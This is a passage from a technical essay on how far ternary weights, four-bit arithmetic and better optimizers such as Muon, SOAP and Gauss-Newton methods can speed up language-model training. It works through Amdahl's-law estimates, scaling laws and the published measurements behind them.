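The ceiling would limit ternary models only if a 16-bit model stores more than this per parameter in practice. Knowledge tests give some indirect evidence of such a limit. In OpenBMB's 8-billion-parameter model, ternary weights lowered four knowledge scores by an average of 4.5 points and five commonsense scores by 1.7 points. Malik and colleagues' converted model lost the most on knowledge-heavy tests. However, OpenBMB's two reasoning and math scores fell by 5.9 points, so ternary weights may simply lower scores more on harder tests. *Spectra 1.1* also gives some evidence against a storage limit. If its models had been running out of storage capacity, extra parameters should have helped more than extra text, and they did not.

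For a fixed amount of memory, the maximum information the weights can hold is the same at every precision, because halving the bits per weight doubles the number of weights. But training compute depends on how much information each parameter holds, because every additional parameter adds operations for every token.

### Cheaper deployment without cheaper training

When a chip generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so smaller weights speed up generation. BitNet's 2-billion-parameter model needs 0.4 GB for its weights outside the embeddings, compared with 2.6 GB for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Georganas and colleagues packed ternary weights more tightly than existing formats do, which alone made several ternary models generate text up to 1.27 times as fast.

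Training uses each weight for many tokens at a time, so its speed depends more on arithmetic than on reading weights. Ternary training still does its multiplications in ordinary precision. OpenBMB measured 148 trillion operations per second per chip in ternary training and 155 trillion in full-precision training, so rounding slowed the run by 4.5%.

Better hardware could reverse this, but the possible gain is limited. Malekar, Elbtity and Zand (2024), in *MatMul or No MatMul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs*, point out that 1-bit models leave the attention heads in higher precision, and adapt Amdahl's law to estimate the effect. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

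1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

The same law applies to training. The forward pass is about a third of the operations, so even if ternary arithmetic made it take no time, the run would be at most 1.5 times as fast. With rounding only in the last 10% of training, as ParetoQ recommends, the run would be at most 1.03 times as fast. With a low-bit share of 47%, the highest in the table above, the limit is 1.19 times.

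A ternary model can need less memory than a smaller full-precision model but more computation to train. OpenBMB's 8-billion-parameter ternary model averages 77.8 on eleven benchmarks, while the 3-billion-parameter full-precision model averages 74.4. Based on OpenBMB's estimate of a sixfold memory reduction, the ternary model needs about 2.7 GB, less than half as much as the smaller model in BF16. But training the ternary model takes about 2.7 times as many operations per token.

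Most of the potential saving is in the backward pass, but to get it, the gradients would also have to use fewer than four bits. Ternary training does not test whether gradients can use so few bits, because its gradients update the master weights in high precision.

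## How much faster cheaper arithmetic makes a training run

Thinking Machines Lab lists the GB300's peak speeds as 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 5 in MXFP8 and 15 in NVFP4, so a run that consisted entirely of matrix multiplication could be six times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16. In measurements, training steps with most of their multiplications in four bits are typically only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as in BF16, and about twice as fast at best. Headline figures usually describe only the multiplications. For example, NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* reports that the multiplications run seven times as fast as on the older Hopper chips, but gives no figure for a whole run.

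### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 594 billion parameters for each token. Its expert layers run the forward pass in NVFP4 and the backward pass in MXFP8 with stochastic rounding. The company also quantized the data that chips send each other, because faster arithmetic had made communication a bottleneck.

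In the company's largest jobs, this recipe made pretraining 8% faster and reinforcement learning 20% faster than using MXFP8 throughout. The gain over BF16 would be larger. NVIDIA measured MXFP8 training as 1.32 times as fast as BF16, and multiplying that by 1.08 gives a pretraining speedup of about 1.43 times, although the two figures come from different models.

Reinforcement learning gains more because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. Generation speeds up when the chip reads 4.5 bits per weight instead of 8.25. If faster reading were the only saving, a 20% gain would mean that reading these weights had taken about 37% of the time. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) reports shorter generation times with both formats and rewards close to those of BF16.

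Because the formats never change, the company also doesn't need to calibrate a four-bit version at the end. It took a similar approach with a smaller model two weeks later. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes training most of the weights in NVFP4 and the last four layers in MXFP8.

### What an 8% speedup implies

Amdahl's law, which set the limits for ternary training, also gives a rough idea of how much of this run the faster format affected. This illustration assumes that the affected part took a fraction f of the original time and became three times as fast, which is the ratio of the two peak speeds. The new run then takes 1 − 2f ÷ 3 of the original time. For an overall speedup of 1.08, that has to equal 1 ÷ 1.08, or 0.926, so f is about 0.11. Making that part infinitely fast would give an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.11), or about 1.125, which is only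 about 4% faster than the recipe already achieves.

A fraction of 0.11 is plausible. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which expert layers took more than half of the time in large training runs. The forward pass does a third of the operations, so the expert layers' forward pass might take about a sixth of the total time, and some of that goes to communication.

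The calculation is still crude, for several reasons:

- Real multiplications may not become three times as fast. If they became only twice as fast, f would be 0.15 and the limit about 17%.
- Part of the 8% may come from quantized communication instead of faster arithmetic.
- Converting numbers to NVFP4 takes time, which the law counts as a smaller gain from the arithmetic.
- Chips compute and communicate at the same time. If communication is the slower of the two, faster arithmetic saves nothing.

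The 12.5% limit also applies only to this recipe. Using four bits in the backward pass as well would increase f.

### Where the rest of the time goes

Panferov and colleagues timed each operation in a 1.1-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090. All the linear layers inside the network used NVFP4 in both passes, and training was 1.85 times as fast as in BF16. Adding up the forward and backward times gives this breakdown:

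| Operation | Share of time in the NVFP4 run |
|---|---|
| Four-bit matrix multiplication | 22% |
| Attention | 20% |
| Output layer | 15% |
| Normalization | 14% |
| Conversion to NVFP4 | 13% |
| Activation function | 6% |
| Everything else | 10% |

If the four-bit multiplications took no time, this run would be only 1.28 times as fast as it is now. Panferov and colleagues expect the other operations to take a smaller share of the time in larger models. On eight B200 chips, the speedup over BF16 rose from 1.48 for a model with 3.3 billion parameters to 1.68 for one with 11 billion, still far below the theoretical 4.

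Four-bit hardware does not automatically make attention faster. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) explains that once the matrix products take less time, most of the time goes to the softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1, and to steps that must wait for each other. Lower precision in attention and the projections around it made a full training step of an 8-billion-parameter model 1.09 to 1.14 times as fast. But the model's initial outputs differed greatly from those in BF16, and the test was too short to show whether the model would train well.

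Converting values to a low-precision format takes time because the software has to find scales, round the values and often store them in two layouts, one for each direction in which a multiplication reads the matrix. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out that NVFP4's tensor-wide scale adds a delay, because the chip can't pack any values until it has found the largest one in the whole tensor. MXFP4 needs only the largest value in each block of 32. Expert layers add more work. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes padding each expert's tokens with zeros, typically to a multiple of 128, so an expert with 130 tokens would do as much work as one with 256.

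This overhead can cancel the whole gain. *miniTE* (2026) tested a split similar to Inkling's during reinforcement learning, with NVFP4 in the experts' forward pass and BF16 in the backward pass. Its training updates were 1.39 times as fast as in BF16 and 1.47 times as fast as with NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software, so NVFP4 with the standard software was about 5% slower than BF16. Some of miniTE's gain probably comes from better software, because even if the experts' forward multiplications became six times as fast, they would have to take up a third of the BF16 run's time to explain a speedup of 1.39.

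A GB300 can read or write 8 terabytes of memory per second, according to Sul and colleagues. To run at peak speed, it must perform about 1,900 NVFP4 operations for every byte it moves, compared with about 310 in BF16. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations. In NVFP4, the chip reads 2n² values of 4.5 bits and writes n² results in BF16, about 3.1n² bytes in total. Memory is therefore the bottleneck when n is below about 2,900, compared with about 940 in BF16. Normalization and activation functions perform few operations per value, so memory speed limits them in any format.

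**Communication.** In a large mixture-of-experts model, most of a token's experts are on other chips. For a token with 7,168 activations and an expert with an inner width of 2,048, the expert's forward arithmetic at peak speed takes 35 nanoseconds in BF16 but only 6 in NVFP4. Sending the activations to the expert and back in BF16 takes 32 nanoseconds over the GB300's fast links, which carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. BF16 arithmetic takes long enough to hide this transfer, but NVFP4 arithmetic finishes before the transfer does. Sending the activations in NVFP4 as well would cut the transfer to 9 nanoseconds.

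Better scheduling can therefore speed up training as much as a new number format. Sul and colleagues made a production run on 512 chips 1.41 times as fast with a new system for expert layers, mainly by overlapping communication and computation more efficiently. Training runs often have plenty of idle capacity to recover. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a training run for a 535-billion-parameter model that used only 21.5% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

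Keeping some layers above four bits, as NVIDIA did in Nemotron 3 Ultra, can have little effect on training speed. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, keeping the last 4 of 32 blocks in BF16 slowed training by only 2%.

### Runs with all three multiplications in four bits

NVIDIA measured a 1.59-times speedup over BF16 when it used NVFP4 in both passes and kept the last four layers in BF16. This run was 1.20 times as fast as NVIDIA's MXFP8 run, compared with 1.08 times for Inkling's more cautious recipe. Part of the difference may come from batch size, because NVIDIA used the memory saved by NVFP4 to process twice as many sequences at a time.

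The gain could be larger on a GB300. NVIDIA's tests used B200 chips, which belong to the same generation as the GB200, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* puts the GB200's FP4 peak at only twice its FP8 speed. If doubling the speed of part of the run explains the factor of 1.20, that part originally took about a third of the run's time. Tripling its speed instead would raise the factor to about 1.29, if memory and communication kept up.

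Faster recipes can have a higher loss. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measured speed and loss on an 8-billion-parameter model, with four bits in all three multiplications. The last two columns show each speedup divided by the extra compute needed to close the loss gap, as estimated from the fit by Kaplan and colleagues.

| Recipe | Speed relative to BF16 | Gap on last training batch | Gap on separate text | Net speedup, training gap | Net speedup, separate text |
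|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, standard software | 1.47 | 1.34% | 0.4% | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 0.3% | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 2.11% | −0.3% | 1.30 | 2.10 |
| MXFP4 without Hadamard transform | 2.01 | 6.53% | 6.7% | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The fastest recipe is worse than BF16 overall because it would need about three and a half times as much compute to reach the same loss, far more than its speed saves. Adding the Hadamard transform reduces speed by less than 2% and removes most of the gap in loss.

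The net gains of the other three recipes are very uncertain. The two measures of loss disagree, four-bit rounding is unlikely to have made the third model better than its BF16 counterpart, and each recipe had only one run. With the larger penalty estimated from NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter test, the net speedups based on training loss would be 0.97, 1.10 and 1.03. The speeds also depend on more than the number format, because the MXFP4 runs processed more sequences at a time than the BF16 run, which had to recompute more of its activations.

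### Arithmetic below four bits

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists no block-scaled formats below four bits for Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, could already multiply matrices of one-bit numbers, but it did so with plain integers, without the block scales that four-bit training relies on. A chip for two-bit or three-bit training would need fast multiplication in a format that also keeps the loss low.

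Such a chip might save less than you would expect from the number of bits. A multiplier multiplies every significant bit of one value by every significant bit of the other, so the number of one-bit products is a rough measure of its area and energy use.

| Format | Significant bits | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 |
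| Ternary | 1 | 1 |

Going from BF16 to FP4 removes 60 of the 64 one-bit products in each multiplication, and going on to ternary values can remove only 3 more. The rest of the work hardly changes. The chip still has to add each result to a running sum, usually in FP32, because a four-bit sum would lose most of what was added to it. It also has to apply the scales, which in NVFP4 means multiplying two E4M3 numbers for every 16 pairs of values. That takes 16 one-bit products, or one per pair, as many as the ternary multiplication itself.

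Suppose, for illustration, that adding a result to the running sum takes as much work as 8 one-bit products. Going from FP8 to FP4 then cuts the total from 24 to 13, a factor of 1.8, and going from FP4 to ternary cuts it to 10, a further factor of 1.3. The actual ratios depend on the circuit and on how much of the chip its designers give to each format.

Data movement also falls slowly as precision drops. With a scale for every 16 values, a two-bit format takes 2.5 bits per value, compared with 4.5 for a four-bit format, but the results of each multiplication would still be in BF16. For the square matrices above, total memory traffic would fall by only 16%.

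Even a chip that doubled the speed of four-bit (FP4) multiplications would make training only 1.12 times as fast in the model that Panferov and colleagues timed. Under the scaling-law fit by Kaplan and colleagues, a loss increase of about 0.6% would cancel that gain.

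## How much faster an optimizer could be

Optimizers have no known limit as simple as the one-bit limit on precision. Theorists have proved limits for some classes of mathematical problems, and one experiment has estimated how much faster optimizers could still train small language models.

### Why gradient descent is slow in a narrow valley

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is

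loss = ½ × (10,000x² + y²).

The loss forms a long valley, with steep sides in the x direction and a gently sloping floor in the y direction. The numbers 10,000 and 1 are the curvatures, which measure how quickly the slope changes in each direction. At (1, 1), the gradient is (10,000, 1). The minimum, at (0, 0), is equally far away in both directions, but the gradient points almost straight across the valley.

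Plain gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, multiplied by a learning rate η. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 10,000η and y by 1 − η. If η is above 0.0002, x overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the steep direction limits the learning rate. At η = 0.0001, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 0.01% per step.

The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ, which is 10,000 here. On a quadratic loss like this one, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, while acceleration, a form of momentum, needs a number proportional to √κ. Acceleration continues part of the previous movement at each step, so small moves along the valley floor add up. In Yurii Nesterov's version, which *Convex Optimization* (2014) describes, each step adds (√κ − 1) ÷ (√κ + 1) of the last movement, or 98% of it in this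 example. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature. Here it divides 10,000x by 10,000 and y by 1, so it reaches the minimum in one step.

| Method | Steps grow in proportion to | Steps to bring y from 1 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (η = 0.0001) | κ | About 69,000 |
| Nesterov's method | √κ | About 920 |
| Newton's method | Independent of κ | 1 |

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, so even Newton's method would need many steps. It also needs the Hessian, a matrix that shows how the slope for each weight changes as any weight moves. For a model with 150 million parameters, the Hessian has 2.25 × 10¹⁶ entries. In directions where the loss curves downward, dividing the slope by the negative curvature moves the weights toward higher loss.

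### AdamW, SOAP and Muon as cheap curvature corrections

A preconditioner transforms the gradient to even out progress along steep and shallow directions. Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian as its preconditioner. To save computation, practical optimizers build preconditioners from the gradients themselves, which tend to be larger in steep directions.

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It changes the weight by

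−η × m ÷ √v

and also shrinks it slightly toward zero. If one weight's gradients are typically 10,000 times larger than another's, dividing by √v removes the difference.

This works only if the valley lines up with the individual weights. Suppose the example valley is turned by 45 degrees, so that the loss is steep when x and y move together and shallow when they move in opposite directions. The curvature along each weight is then about 5,000, so AdamW scales both by about the same factor and κ stays at 10,000.

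Newer optimizers use the fact that weights come in matrices. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, describe how they are related. Shampoo, the oldest of them, keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient of a weight matrix. These averages, L and R, record how the rows and the columns of the gradient vary together. The update is

L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4).

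A full preconditioner for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while L and R together have about 34 million.

SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam:

1. It finds the eigenvectors of L and R, which are the directions in which the rows and columns vary independently.
2. It rotates the gradient into these directions.
3. It applies Adam to each entry of the rotated matrix.
4. It rotates the result back and updates the weights.

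Rotating the coordinates this way would line them up with the steep and shallow directions of the turned valley, so Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate would work again.

Muon keeps only a running average of the gradient, the momentum matrix M. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets every strength to 1, a step called orthogonalization. The table compares orthogonalization with Adam for a small momentum matrix. Without averaging over steps, Adam keeps only the sign of each entry.

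| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 5.05, 4.95 | 4.95, 5.05 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Muon's update | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Adam's update, without averaging | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 and 0 |

Muon gives the weak direction as much weight as the strong one, while this version of Adam removes the weak direction. In practice, Adam averages over many steps, so the difference is usually smaller.

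Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication that push the singular values toward 1. In a simple version, each round changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

Muon and Shampoo are closely related. If Shampoo doesn't average over steps, L is GGᵀ and R is GᵀG, and each of its two factors divides every singular value of the gradient G by that value's square root. Together, the two factors set every singular value to 1, as Muon does.

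AdamW stores two numbers per weight and Muon only one, but Muon needs extra matrix multiplications. For a square matrix, SOAP stores about six numbers per weight: AdamW's two, plus L, R and their eigenvectors. Khona and colleagues traced SOAP's instability at large batch sizes to eigenvectors that lagged behind the gradients. They removed the loss spikes by updating the eigenvectors at every step and estimating L and R differently.

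### Lower bounds on the number of steps

A lower bound is a proof that no method in a given class can be guaranteed to finish in fewer than a certain number of steps. Theorists prove one by constructing a function that is hard for every method in the class. Nesterov's example, which *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) describes, is a quadratic that links each coordinate only to its neighbors. If a method starts at zero, the first gradient is nonzero only in the first coordinate. Each later step provides information about one more coordinate, so after k steps the method has none about the coordinates beyond the kth.

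In *Lectures on optimization* (2026), the bound assumes that the function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and that its curvature stays below some maximum. It also assumes a first-order method, which here means one that moves only in combinations of the gradients it has already computed. If the curvature also has a positive minimum, the worst-case number of steps grows in proportion to √κ. Nesterov's method achieves this rate, so other first-order methods can improve on its worst case by at most a constant factor.

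The theorem also applies only when the number of steps is less than half the number of dimensions. This excludes the two-weight valley, since a quadratic in d dimensions can be solved exactly in d + 1 steps, as *On Lower and Upper Bounds in Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2014) points out. A language model easily meets the requirement because it has billions of weights and trains for far fewer steps.

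Language models do not meet the other assumptions. Their loss is not convex, and each gradient comes from a random batch of text. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved a bound for this harder setting. Finding the lowest point of a general non-convex function is intractable, so their bound concerns an easier goal, a point where the size of the gradient is at most ε. They assume that

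- the starting loss is at most Δ above the minimum,
- the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved,
- the noisy gradients are correct on average, with a variance of at most σ².

In the worst case, every method then needs at least a constant times

Δ × L × σ² ÷ ε⁴

noisy gradients, so halving ε takes 16 times as many. The hard function is again a chain, but now the noise usually hides the next link. SGD achieves this rate, which makes it optimal in this setting, up to a constant. If an example's gradient changes smoothly between nearby points, and the method can evaluate the same example at two points, the best rate improves to 1/ε³. Halving ε then takes 8 times as many gradients.

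In *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2020) showed that noisy curvature measurements can also improve the rate to 1/ε³ if the curvature changes smoothly. Third and higher derivatives don't improve the rate further, although each additional derivative would if there were no noise.

None of these results gives a maximum speedup for a real language model. They leave out constant factors, and nobody knows the right values of Δ, L and σ for a large model. They also concern reaching a small gradient, which does not guarantee a low loss. Finally, they describe the hardest functions in a broad class, which lack the regularities that a good optimizer exploits. AdamW or Muon can therefore train a transformer faster than SGD, even though SGD is optimal in the worst case.

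### The error that comes from finite data

The information in the data limits what even a perfect optimizer can learn. Suppose we use least squares to fit a single weight, and each example gives the weight's true value plus random noise with variance σ². The least-squares estimate is the average of the examples, and with D examples its expected squared error is σ² ÷ D. If σ² is 1 and there are 100 examples, the expected squared error is 0.01. Newton's method finds the average in one step and gradient descent may take thousands, but both end with the same error. With N weights and many more examples than weights, the error in the predictions is about σ² × N ÷ D, and no method can guarantee a smaller error without prior knowledge of the weights.

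The 2019 paper by Arjevani and colleagues cites a similar result for noisy convex problems. The number of gradients needed to reach a gradient of size ε is, up to constants,

√(Δ × L) ÷ ε + σ² ÷ ε².

The first part is the work needed to optimize without noise, and the second is the extra work needed to estimate from noisy data. Acceleration can reduce only the first part. Halving ε doubles the first part and quadruples the second, so the second eventually dominates as ε shrinks. In the non-convex bound, the two parts are multiplied instead of added, so they can't be separated as cleanly.

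In the usual scaling law for language models, the data term, B × D^(−β), combines error from having limited text with error from slow progress along shallow directions. A better optimizer could remove much of the second kind but not the first, so a large token speedup is possible only if the second kind makes up most of the term. The fitted laws do not separate the two.

### Critical batch size

A larger batch averages over more text, so its gradient is less noisy and training takes fewer steps. Once the noise is small, however, averaging over still more text hardly helps. Kaplan and colleagues fitted this trade-off with a formula that is equivalent to

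steps = S_min + E_min ÷ B.

B is the batch size in tokens. S_min is the number of steps needed with exact gradients, and E_min is the number of tokens needed with very small batches. The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and tokens.

Correcting for curvature mainly reduces S_min. For example, if the old optimizer has an S_min of 10,000 and the new one 2,000, and both have an E_min of 10 billion tokens, their critical batch sizes are 1 million and 5 million tokens.

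| Batch size (tokens) | Steps, old | Steps, new | Tokens, old | Tokens, new | Speedup at this batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 102,000 | 11 billion | 10.2 billion | 1.08 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 12,000 | 20 billion | 12 billion | 1.7 |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 3,000 | 110 billion | 30 billion | 3.7 |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 2,100 | 1,010 billion | 210 billion | 4.8 |

With batches of 100 million tokens, the new optimizer takes 4.8 times fewer steps than the old one, but it still processes 19 times as many tokens as the old one does with the smallest batches. A developer who wants to save compute would use small batches, where the new optimizer needs only 7% fewer tokens. Large batches mainly help developers finish sooner, because they can divide each batch among more chips.

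Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, proved that Muon's advantage depends on batch size in a simple model of factual recall. A single weight matrix has to link each input to the correct output, and the frequency of the ith fact is proportional to i^(−α). If the model represents each input with d numbers and sees B examples, the number of facts it learns in its first step is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

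- Muon: the smaller of d^(1 + 1/(2α)) and B^(1/α)
- SGD: the smaller of d^(1/(2α)) and B^(1/α)

With d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, a model learns about 10 facts from a batch of 30 examples with either optimizer. If the batch has 1 million examples, the model learns about 10,000 facts with Muon but still only about 10 with SGD. At that batch size, Muon's first step is as good as a step of Newton's method. In a simplified analysis of later steps, SGD eventually progresses at the same rate as Muon, so most of Muon's advantage comes early in training.

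Language models show a similar pattern. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained a 150-million-parameter model to a fixed loss with different batch sizes. The number of steps needed leveled off at a batch size of about 4 million tokens with AdamW and about 12 million with SOAP and Muon. Khona and colleagues found that SOAP and Muon still trained much larger models well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse.

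### Whether an optimizer can improve the scaling exponent

An optimizer that only changes the constant in a scaling law gives the same token speedup at every scale, while one that improves the exponent gives a larger speedup as runs grow. Suppose the part of the loss that more data can remove falls as D^(−0.30) with one optimizer and D^(−0.33) with another, where D is the number of training tokens. Halving that part of the loss takes 10.1 times as many tokens with the first and 8.2 times as many with the second, so the second optimizer's token speedup grows by a factor of 1.23 with each halving.

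In theory, an optimizer can have a better exponent than gradient descent when gradients are exact. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for quadratics whose curvatures follow a power law. If the error falls as 1/k with gradient descent, where k is the number of steps, it falls as 1/k² with acceleration. Reducing the error 10,000-fold takes 10,000 times as many steps with gradient descent but only 100 times as many with acceleration. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, proved that Muon also has a better exponent than gradient descent in a model of factual recall. However, exact gradients are equivalent to unlimited data in every batch, so these results are about the number of steps needed, not the number of tokens.

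For small batches that use each example once, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, found that a better optimizer can reduce the tokens needed too, at least in a linear model with random features. Ordinary momentum, which averages over a fixed number of recent steps, has the same scaling exponents as SGD. Their method, DANA, averages over a growing part of the run and limits the influence of that average to keep training stable. If the typical size of the jth input feature is 1/j, t steps of DANA achieve about as much as t^1.5 steps of SGD, ignoring constants. DANA would then need 10,000 steps to match a million steps of SGD.

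The targets in that model contain no noise, so there is no statistical floor like the one in the least-squares example. Still, DANA also had a better exponent than SGD when the researchers trained LSTMs on text. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to transformers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and the resulting optimizer's advantage over AdamW grew with scale.

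Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how the error of a random-feature model falls as the model gets larger. The exponent was 0.31 with a simplified version of Muon, 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.12 with gradient descent. But each method ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, so the slower ones may have left the larger models undertrained, which could explain at least part of the difference in exponents.

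By contrast, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, found the same data exponent for seven optimizers, including SGD, Adam and Muon. They trained a single layer like the output layer of a language model and split its loss into a radial part, which is high when the model's predictions are not confident enough, and a tangential part, which is high when its weights point in the wrong direction. With Adam, the radial part falls as t^(−0.48) and the tangential part as t^(−0.08), where t is the number of steps. With SGD, both parts fall roughly as t^(−1/3).

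The exponents nearly satisfy one relation for all seven optimizers:

2 × radial exponent + tangential exponent = 1.

In the theory, (radial loss)² × (tangential loss) therefore falls as 1/D. A higher learning rate reduces the radial loss but increases the tangential loss. Their total is lowest when the radial loss is twice the tangential loss, and if tuning maintains that ratio, both fall as D^(−1/3). The measured exponent of the tuned loss was 0.341 for both SGD and Adam. A better optimizer or learning-rate schedule lowered the constant but did not change the exponent.

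Experiments on real language models cannot yet settle the question. Volkova and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. When they fitted a separate law for each optimizer, the data exponent was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon. Muon's fit also had a lower loss with unlimited parameters and text (1.90 against 2.11), so its smaller exponent does not mean it would eventually fall behind. These exponents are unreliable because very different pairs of constants and exponents matched the data almost equally well. A law that used the same exponents for all optimizers, but gave each its own data multiplier, predicted the losses of the largest models with less than half the error of the separate laws. A constant speedup is therefore a reasonable assumption within this range of sizes, though a small difference in exponents could still matter in much larger runs.

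### The full Gauss-Newton experiment

Abreu and colleagues tried to measure how much better curvature correction could help if its cost did not matter. They trained models with 45 million and 150 million parameters using the Gauss-Newton method, a variant of Newton's method. It includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats those outputs as linear functions of the weights. The resulting matrix is

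G = JᵀHJ,

where J shows how the outputs change with the weights and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. With cross-entropy loss, G has no negative curvature, which avoids one of the problems with Newton's method. The method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of G.

G is too large to store, so Abreu and colleagues approximated each update indirectly:

1. They replaced the network with a linear approximation around its current weights, and the loss with a quadratic one.
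2. They used Muon to minimize this simplified loss, with many small updates on successive parts of a large batch.
3. They tested several step lengths toward the solution on the real model and kept the best.

All of this counts as one step. They also tested a layerwise version, which solves a separate problem for each layer and ignores how the layers interact.

To compare the minimum number of steps, they gave each optimizer batches well above its critical size. The table shows how many steps the 150-million-parameter model took to reach a loss of 3.25, after a short warm-up with AdamW. The token counts are the batch size times the number of steps.

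| Optimizer | Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 40 million | About 860 | 35 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |

The full method needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP and 16 times fewer than Muon. The layerwise version, which treats each weight matrix separately as SOAP and Muon do, took only 1.4 times as many steps as the full one. This suggests that SOAP and Muon fall short mainly because their corrections within each layer are crude, rather than because they ignore interactions between layers. Using the exact loss in place of the quadratic approximation made little difference.

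At ordinary batch sizes, Gauss-Newton's saving in steps did not mean a saving in tokens. In a second test, every run used 3 billion tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW's loss stayed above 4.4. But with batches of 1.2 million tokens, AdamW reached 3.4, a slightly lower loss from the same number of tokens. SOAP did about as well as Gauss-Newton at batch sizes up to 4 million tokens.

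Abreu and colleagues describe their implementation as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but their chip times suggest a larger difference. In the batch-size tests, training the 150-million-parameter model took 6 to 20 hours on one H100 chip with the standard optimizers, and one to three days on four H100s with Gauss-Newton. Even the shortest Gauss-Newton runs used almost five times as much chip time as the longest standard ones.

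The small Muon updates also have to run one after another. Each covers about 131,000 tokens, so a batch of 240 million tokens requires about 1,800 of them, and the 54 steps require almost 100,000 in total. To train faster in practice, developers would need a way to find a similar update without this long sequence.

The result is a practical estimate of how much optimizers could still improve, not a proven limit. It suggests a possible 5.4-fold reduction in steps relative to SOAP, or 2.4 doublings in speed, if developers can use enormous batches. It shows almost no reduction in tokens relative to SOAP at batch sizes of up to 4 million. That could change in larger runs, because in the fit by Kaplan and colleagues the critical batch size grows as the loss falls, so better models can use larger batches without wasting as much text.

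The experiment could also underestimate what is possible. Sharing information between steps improved the results, which suggests that Muon did not solve each simplified problem exactly. Abreu and colleagues also expect that, on the same text, this version of Gauss-Newton will do no better than small-batch Muon on the real model, because it uses Muon in the same way on an approximation of that model. Other optimizers do not have that limit. DANA, for example, gets its theoretical advantage from a longer memory of past gradients, without measuring curvature.

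## Measured speedups of Muon and SOAP over AdamW

Published estimates of the speedup from newer optimizers range from about 1.1 to 3 times. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list the speedups claimed for ten optimizers: 1.4 times for SOAP, 3 times for DION, and 2 times for the other eight, including Muon. When they compared several of these methods with a carefully tuned AdamW, no speedup exceeded 1.4 times, and the best at 1.2 billion parameters was about 1.1 times.

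### How comparisons inflate a speedup

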